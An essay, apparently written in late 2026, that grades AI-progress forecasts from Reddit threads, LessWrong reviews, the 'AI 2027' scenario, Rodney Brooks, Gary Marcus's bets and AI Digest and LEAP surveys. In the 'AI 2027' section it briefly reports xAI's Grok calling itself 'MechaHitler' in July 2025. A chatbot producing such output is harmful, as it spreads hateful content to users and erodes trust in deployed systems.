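Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on the terms of their bet in advance. Most people who predict AI milestones online leave more room to dispute whether they were right. A few have given dates and claims clear enough to check, and some of them later graded their own predictions.

### Dates for AGI on r/singularity

Since about 2017, r/singularity has held a prediction thread around the end of each year. The opening post asks when users expect AGI (artificial general intelligence), superintelligence far beyond human ability, and the singularity, when machine intelligence would transform life beyond recognition. Anyone with a Reddit account can reply, but people who expect little from AI have no strong reason to visit the forum. Users also choose their own definitions, so one may count a chatbot that answers questions on any subject as AGI while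 another does not.

Nobody appears to have graded these threads systematically, so there is no reliable figure for how many of the predicted dates have proved wrong. A simple count would also be unfair to the forum. Suppose 100 users reply, 20 of them name 2026 or earlier, and 2026 ends without AGI. The count would be 20 misses and no hits, because nobody can yet check the other 80 answers. Treated as a single forecast, the 100 answers gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2026, for a Brier score of 0.04. Ten yearly threads would also not be ten independent tests, since they are all about the same event.

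Individual follow-ups are more informative because they include the forecaster's reasons. In 2020 a blogger predicted on Facebook that AGI was one to three years away, and revisited the prediction in *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023). People kept saying that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 couldn't do some task, and others kept finding a prompt that made it succeed. The blogger was persuaded by the writer Gwern's maxim that a test can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence. The maxim is a good reason to distrust lists of things a model can't do, but it isn't evidence that the model can do them, and AGI within three years would have required many of those abilities.

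Polls are easier to summarise than threads, but their fixed options limit precision. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, users of the Effective Altruism Forum chose from 21 options ranging from 2026 to "never". Their median for AI that can do experts' intellectual work was 2035, but the neighbouring options were 2032 and 2037. The earliest option, 2026, is only now arriving.

### Jessica Taylor's yearly reviews

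Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, collects other people's AI predictions each year and grades them when they expire. The series began with *2023 in AI predictions*, which Taylor compiled from email reminders. Some early entries were too vague to grade, such as one user's prediction that the problem of aligning AI would "hit us like a train in 3 to 12 months".

The latest review grades 11 predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025. Eight expected too much of AI, one expected too little, one was correct and one was partly correct. The misses vary a good deal in size:

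| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A model as good as OpenAI's o3 will fit in 256 GB of graphics memory by the third quarter of 2025 | One did in the fourth quarter |
| AI will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025 | The best score was 37.2% |
| An OpenAI o-series model will solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 (60% chance) | None did |
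| The AI agent Manus will replace half of white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement | It did not |
| AI will still fail a word puzzle, or a similar one that is easy for people, in 2025 | AI solved it |

The last prediction was Taylor's own, from 2023, and concerned a puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions. A reader found that both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved the puzzle on the first attempt. Taylor had underestimated how much reasoning models would improve.

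Aidan McLau's Millennium Prize prediction for 2025 was wrong, with a Brier score of 0.36. But OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems less than nine months after the deadline, decades before the date in Grace's 2023 survey. McLau's forecast and the one about white-collar jobs are both graded "false", although the jobs forecast was much further from the truth.

Taylor warns that the list is a convenience sample. People who make striking predictions about the next year or two are more likely than others to expect impressive AI, so the eight overestimates can't show that LessWrong users as a whole were too optimistic. Collecting predictions by hand also introduces mistakes. A reader pointed out that Taylor had attached the date 2035 to a forecast about the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that might be, and Taylor replaced the entry.

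Even predictions with deadlines can be hard to grade. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that lines of code are a poor measure because a simple script can generate any number of them. One reader thought Amodei probably did mean lines of code. Another cited an evaluation that found the claim false by that measure even at Anthropic, which might be expected to use its own product heavily.

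Some forecasters repeat a failed prediction with a later date. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025, defined as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as Taelin does. Taelin then predicted that AGI would "more likely than not" arrive in 2026.

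Someone who does this every year will be right eventually, so it is fairer to score the whole series. If a forecaster gives 80% to the coming year five times in a row and the event happens in the fifth, the average Brier score is

(4 × 0.8² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.52,

about twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

Taylor's list also includes predictions with 2026 deadlines. David Patterson saw "zero chance" that AGI, defined as AI capable of all jobs, would not arrive by the end of the year. With less than a month left, AI is still far from being able to do every job.

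Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. This was probably right for software, if succeeding half the time is enough. By November 2026 public models had reached 27 hours on METR's measure, which doubles about every 3.6 months. Counting back 4.7 months to the end of June gives

27 / 2^(4.7/3.6) ≈ 11 hours.

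METR measures how long the task would take a person, however, and a model may need much less time to do it.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo posted a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong. It described the state of AI year by year, and several of its claims are specific enough to check.

| Claim | Scenario's date | Outcome |
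|---|---|---|
| Companies adapt large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | 2022 | Correct |
| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, amid enormous hype | 2023 | Roughly correct |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Largely reached in 2022 |
| The age of the AI assistant begins | 2026 | Early: in wide use by 2023 |
| AI makes propaganda and censorship much more effective | Through the 2020s | Weaker than predicted |

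The Diplomacy result came from Meta's program Cicero, which ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Kokotajlo had expected companies to combine language models with methods for playing strategy games, first to master Diplomacy and then to build useful assistants. Instead, chatbots became useful assistants without that step.

Kokotajlo's technical forecasts were good for their time. Hypermind's crowd made its first MATH forecast in the same month, and it was far too low, but the two can't be ranked because Kokotajlo made no forecast for MATH. He also expected AI progress on Diplomacy and assistants to come later than it did.

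The social forecasts were weaker. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, and has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. The scenario gave no probabilities, so readers cannot calculate a Brier score or tell which parts he was most confident about. People who praise it can also choose which sentences to count.

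### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's next scenario, "AI 2027", had more numbers. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, and published it on April 3, 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence over the course of 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the 2025 part of the project's own scenario. For each measure, it estimates how fast the world moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

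| Measure | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among US companies |

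The SWE-bench forecast was the clearest miss. The record was 72% when the scenario was written. The scenario predicted a rise of 13 points, to 85%, within a few months, but the record rose by only 2.5 points. At the end of 2025 the best score was still only 81%.

The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used, because the published graph of how quickly AI would take on longer programming tasks contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph and 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast. The 104% figure is better evidence about the model.

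Another low grade needs the opposite correction. The authors estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research and found progress well behind schedule, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their starting point was too high, so the grade combines that error with any error in the predicted pace.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, and those were mostly on pace. The plain average of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors instead gave each category equal weight, which produced the lower figure of about 65%, even though they had an obvious interest in a good grade.

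The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. As predicted, companies advertised agents that could book trips or order food, few people used them, and coding agents took off. Some predictions were easy to get right. The authors admit that their description of how companies train a model to follow a written set of principles was already true when the scenario came out. The prediction that models in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024 was harder to judge. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the authors were unsure whether to count this because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

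Outside graders reached similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario dated to August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described the delay as "weeks, not months". But the scenario was only five months old in August, so a one-month delay means progress at about 83% of the predicted pace. If the delay grew in proportion, it would reach several months by 2027.

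*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the project, follows 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all 53 predictions and 87% of the 31 with a definite verdict. A stricter count would include only the 17 that were confirmed or ahead of schedule, because predictions that are "on track" have not come true yet.

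The tracker's author concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example was Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before an AI does so in the scenario. Finding such flaws is itself a capability, so a simpler reading is that AI became good at hacking sooner than predicted and improved at SWE-bench later than predicted.

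Later in 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from removing the old benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power in late 2025. They thought the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, but its account of mid-2026 had not, because China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

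Progress still looks well behind the scenario on one measure, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. A model run that keeps to the scenario's pace would have AI completing tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's figure is 27 hours at 50% success, and the length at 80% would be shorter. The scenario concerns a company's best internal model, which may be ahead of the public ones, but a more than fourfold gap is large.

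Progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace does not by itself mean that the authors' real beliefs were wrong. One of them wrote in a comment on a sceptic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, that the scenario had been roughly their 80th percentile for speed, so they saw only about a one-in-five chance of faster progress. On that view, progress somewhat slower than the scenario's was the most likely result.

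Graders have treated another well-known forecast, the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", similarly. In it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that openly available models would fall far behind), two as open and two as too early to grade. *How did Leopold do* (2026) instead counts as a miss the forecast that annualised AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026, when the highest figure so far was $60 billion. A commenter objected that it was not yet April, so the deadline had not passed.

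### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Sceptics have also made predictions with dates attached. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a long list on January 1, 2018, covering AI, self-driving cars and space travel. He wanted to counter what he saw as hype, and promised to grade the list every January until 2050.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) gives the rules. "BY 2020" means the event will happen by 2020, "NET 2030" means it will happen no earlier than 2030, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means after 2049. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct once its date arrives without the event, even if the event never happens. Eight of the 14 predictions about AI gave only an earliest date for at least part of the claim, and another was "not in my lifetime". Five had a latest date, and three of those were about what academics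 and journalists would write about the limits of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

By January 2020, five predictions on Brooks's whole list had proved correct, and none had been too pessimistic. Brooks worried that he had been too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, a month after ChatGPT's release, Brooks (2023) still saw "an immense amount of hype".

The predictions that have since come due are a mixed group:

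| Event | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | Lab demo no earlier than 2023, deployed in 2025 | Roughly correct |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | No earlier than 2022 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of stops | No earlier than 2032 | Probably too late |
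| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Correct |

The forecast for conversational agents was good. In 2018, few people would have picked 2025 as the year such systems would be in everyday use. Critics could argue, however, that ChatGPT met the lab standard in late 2022, a few weeks earlier than forecast.

Brooks's grading of his "next big thing" prediction is harder to accept. In January 2024 he counted large language models as having fulfilled it. They were certainly a major development, but they are a form of deep learning, and he had predicted something beyond deep learning. An unsympathetic grader would say that deep learning had its greatest success just after Brooks expected the press to declare its era over.

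Driverless taxis show both the strength and the weakness of the list. In 2019 Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, and Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat them all if that happened. No Tesla robotaxis were on the road that year. Brooks also kept a slide of companies' forecasts for driverless cars as of 2017, and none of them had come true by January 2020.

Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight years before Brooks expected any driverless service to let riders choose their stops. Brooks had written that a truly driverless car has no human operating it remotely, and at that time every Waymo ride had a remote human safety driver. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, and remote staff give guidance when the software can't resolve a situation. The prediction was too pessimistic by the ordinary meaning of "driverless".

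The main test of Brooks's scepticism is still to come. He predicted that robots with dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would be as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048.

### Gary Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, has made both vague and checkable claims. In March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title gave no date or measure, so his supporters and opponents have argued about it ever since. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no AGI by the end of 2029 and listed tasks that would settle it, but Musk did not accept.

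Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, did accept a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds Brundage breaks even only with a probability of at least

20,000 / 22,000 = 91%.

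Three of the tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage can win only if AI does at least one of these, because doing the other seven would not be enough. Judges are also most likely to disagree about these three.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks on the same list by the end of 2025. Of the 11 predictions Taylor graded, only this one was correct. Taylor thought AI could perhaps manage the reading comprehension task, and a reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Even if both were right, that would be only two tasks, fewer than the four Marcus allowed.

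Marcus also predicted that humanoid household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. He didn't set a threshold for "very little", so a few thousand sales could lead to another argument about whether he was right.

### Specialists and sceptics on the same dates

The two sides' specific predictions for 2025 differ surprisingly little. "AI 2027" describes that year's agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and Marcus expected AI to fail most of a list of demanding tasks. Both were right, and neither result favours one view of AI over the other.

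The forecasters' errors differed in size and direction. "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo co-wrote, usually predicted events too early, by one to several months for forecasts made less than a year ahead. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted some capabilities two or three years too late. Brooks was close on conversational AI but apparently predicted one kind of driverless taxi eight years too late. They answered different questions over different periods, so these errors can't be used to rank them.

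Specialists who publish yes-or-no predictions every year have been right about half the time. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The predictions did not include probabilities, so we can't tell whether this is a good record, which depends on how likely each outcome seemed at the time.

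The sceptics' higher success rate has a similar weakness, because someone who says "not yet" will usually be right about any single deadline. Brooks and Marcus deserve the most credit when many well-informed people expected the opposite, as with robotaxis in 2020. The bet with Brundage is a better test than most of their predictions, because Brundage took the other side at long odds and a panel of judges will decide the result after 2027.

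## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, people who followed AI were debating whether progress had stalled. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by December 31, 2025, the revenue of three leading labs, the risk ratings OpenAI would give its own models, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem. All the forecasts had the same deadline and written rules, so the survey is easier to grade than the public predictions Taylor collects.

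### The people who answered

AI Digest advertised the survey on Twitter, to its mailing list and through its contacts, and had 421 respondents after filtering. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. Only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of experience.

Half of AI Digest's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey who named years had expected it in about 2040, but Grace's definition included physical work, while AI Digest's covered only cognitive tasks. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If enthusiasm makes people overestimate progress over the coming year, this group should have done so.

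The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with reported scores far above the existing records on two of the five benchmarks. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after.

### Benchmark scores in 2025

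On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of a strong solution by human experts. The other benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
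| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast combines answers given before the o3 announcement, whose median was about 30 points too low, with answers given after it, whose median was about 10 points too high. OpenAI reported a score of 24% for o3, so AI had passed the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, its FrontierMath result would have looked much like Hypermind's first miss on MATH.

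The later group's overestimate is partly understandable, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was only 18.7%. Epoch AI's reviewer had made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50% because about three-quarters of the problems were labelled as undergraduate or graduate level. The labels were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument, although the benchmark's designers had tried to make guessing almost useless.

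The respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that coding suits reasoning models, or that labs train hard for this test. Others pointed out that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they start to climb. The ceiling does not explain the shortfall, since Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. Part of the explanation may be that several respondents reasoned from o3's reported 72%. AI Digest did not count that score because OpenAI had let the model make five attempts at each problem and kept the best. Under the survey's rules, the record at the end of December 2024 was 62%.

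The starting point was also wrong for Cybench, but this time it was too low. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct record gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Respondents' written reasons suggest that forecasts were also low because some people considered how hard the test was but not how fast scores were rising, and because many thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks for fear of scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried (82%).

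The results for OSWorld and RE-Bench are only approximate. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the forecast and the outcome refer to somewhat different tests. A model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, although respondents with low forecasts thought the benchmark needed visual skills that language models lacked. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, and comes from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested some of the strongest competing models. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average the tasks allow.

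Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 valid ranges (81%) contained it, which is almost exactly right on average, whereas the Metaculus community's ranges had been much too narrow on the AI questions Dillon checked. But only about two in five respondents gave ranges, and they probably took more care than the others. All 684 ranges also concern the same five outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of calibration than 684 ranges for separate outcomes would be.

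### Revenue, public concern and OpenAI's risk ratings

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| OpenAI rates a model "medium" or higher for cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
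| OpenAI rates a model "medium" or higher for autonomy | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, with the total for the year, which is well below that for a fast-growing company. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and only two clearly meant the yearly total.

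Out-of-date information did more damage. AI Digest's figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and by December the labs' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4. Applied to the correct figure, that growth gives

(16 / 4.7) × 6.4 ≈ $21.8 billion,

so the old figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest is a real underestimate of growth, because revenue multiplied by 4.8 in a year. Many respondents had written that they were extending earlier growth of two or three times a year.

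However, respondents overestimated public concern about AI. In April 2025, 2% of people told the polling company Gallup that crime or education was the country's top problem. A minority of respondents forecast more than 5% for AI, and some of them expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push it up the list. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents chose a small round number.

Respondents thought OpenAI's cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would probably rise, and both did within a few months. The biological and chemical question is harder to score because OpenAI replaced the framework behind it in April 2025 with one that defines the risk differently. AI Digest expected to leave the question ungraded, but Epoch AI later listed it as "yes" based on GPT-5.2. The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 if this question is counted as "yes", slightly worse than answering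 50% every time, and 0.14 if it is left out.

Many respondents doubted that a model could help experts devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI's reviewer knows of no case in which one has. Respondents also doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, which could also qualify it for the old "high" rating. OpenAI assigns the rating itself, mostly from tests of its models. A "high" rating doesn't mean that beginners succeed in the laboratory, and few did in the trial that Parry and colleagues studied.

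### Ajeya Cotra and the leaderboard

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, answered the survey on December 13, 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and finished third. Reviewing her answers a year later, she found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and had "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion, which was too low. She had always thought that forecasters usually made the opposite mistake, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI would be.

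Cotra first blamed her revenue error on misreading the question as asking for the year's total, which was about $17 billion and matched her forecast. She then realised that she must have calculated her forecast by multiplying AI Digest's starting value, so the match was a coincidence. Her case supports Epoch AI's view that misreading the question does not explain most of the error.

Forecasters who answered after the o3 announcement had an advantage. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. So 33 of the 40 people ahead of him (83%) had answered after it, though late respondents made up only 67% of the leaderboard.

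Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th. Kokotajlo, Vollmer and Larsen all did especially well on the Cybench and public concern questions. Each did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. Eli Lifland, another colleague, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own rank private. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

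### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP began in June 2025, too late for its experts to forecast that year from the same starting point as AI Digest's readers, and its questions have mostly been different. Its results therefore can't show whether AI Digest's readers are better or worse forecasters than experts.

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP participants predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median expert expected. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, so the median forecast for 2030 was either exactly right or too low.

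The error is smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that the four leading models had each solved one. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total solved by AI. The rules also made the forecast easier to beat. The benchmark's problems change over time and the question counts the best result on any set, so a model needs to do well on only one small set.

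LEAP's next near-term test concerned METR's time horizons. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled professionals, then fits a curve showing how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives it a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

The survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's median.

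The experts' forecast implies slow growth by recent standards. There were 8.4 months left in the year, so going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours means a doubling every

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7.1 months.

METR previously estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. By early 2026 the trend was much faster, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have risen from 1.5 hours to about 7.6 hours by the end of December. It would also have risen from Mythos Preview's score to the experts' median forecast in about two weeks, so that median was very probably too low.

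The panel's forecasts for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success have the same problem. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, Mythos Preview's successors would reach that horizon early in 2027. The experts who named 2030, and whose median date for AGI was 2050, must have expected a marked slowdown or doubted that the trend would hold for longer tasks.

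### AI Digest's second survey and METR's new tasks

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on January 25, 2026. It asked about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. On time horizons it asked for the doubling time, which depends less on any single measurement than a year-end record does. The rules take all the models that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record-setting release, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and calculate

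doubling time = ln 2 / slope.

Manifold ran a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March 2026 its traders gave 36% to a doubling time under 3.5 months, 17% to between 3.5 and 4 months, and 5% to more than 7 months, which puts their median at about 3.9 months. Much of the answer was already known by then. One trader had calculated that the rule would give 3.7 months if METR published nothing after its February measurement of Claude Opus 4.6.

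*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is close to the traders' median. But that figure and the 27-hour horizon come from a new set of tasks. METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the old set had so few long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the November update added much longer tasks, as well as more open-ended ones on which models did worse. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

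The survey's rules allow a new set of tasks if Lifland judges it a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty at each length. METR had already changed its tasks once, early in the year, adding longer ones and removing some with flaws. Horizons from 2025 and November 2026 are therefore not strictly on the same scale.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, makes doubling time look like a sensible choice of measure. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although some times come from a few attempts and others are estimates. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people METR timed would multiply or divide them by 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from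 12 to 62 hours.

This is also the closest the traders and the LEAP panel come to forecasting the same thing. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so the experts' implied doubling time of about seven months can be compared with the traders' 3.9 months. The traders were much nearer to METR's figure of 3.6 months. The comparison is still rough, because the traders forecast a line through a year of models, while the panel forecast a single record at the end of the year.

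### Where the forecasts for 2026 stand

Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 on January 14. They cover several of the same subjects as the survey, and most include a range.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | At least 33% |
| Cotra, January | 50% time horizon of 24 hours (middle range 15 to 40) | 27 hours, on new tasks |
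| Cotra, January | About 80% on the original FrontierMath problems | Probably passed |
| Cotra, January | Annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three labs (middle range $60 billion to $300 billion) | Depends on December's revenue |
| Cotra, January | 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem | Depends on December's poll |
| Cotra, March | 50% time horizon of over 100 hours | 27 hours, on new tasks |
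| Manifold traders, March | Doubling time of about 3.9 months | About 3.6 months, on new tasks |
| LEAP experts, April–May | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8; probably passed |

Cotra's two time-horizon forecasts show how quickly a specialist's view can change. In January, the record horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, but she forecast 24 because progress might be speeding up. Five weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra was working at METR, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low (Cotra, 2026). She guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

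She knew that the February figure was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Her stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Others were surprised too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than its authors had expected.

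November's figure of 27 hours is very close to Cotra's first forecast and far below her second. The first was for the longest horizon METR would report by December 31, so it can be graded on the reported figure. The second was for the kind of task in METR's old set, which can't be used to measure models this strong. She had expected this problem, and also doubted that "time horizon" would mean much for projects lasting several weeks, since people can usually divide them into shorter pieces.

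Cotra forecast that scores on FrontierMath's three original tiers would rise to about 80%. She based this on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines 37 benchmarks. She expected the index to keep rising at its recent pace, from 154 to 169. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. A model that solves nearly all the problems in the hardest tier should score above 80% on the easier ones.

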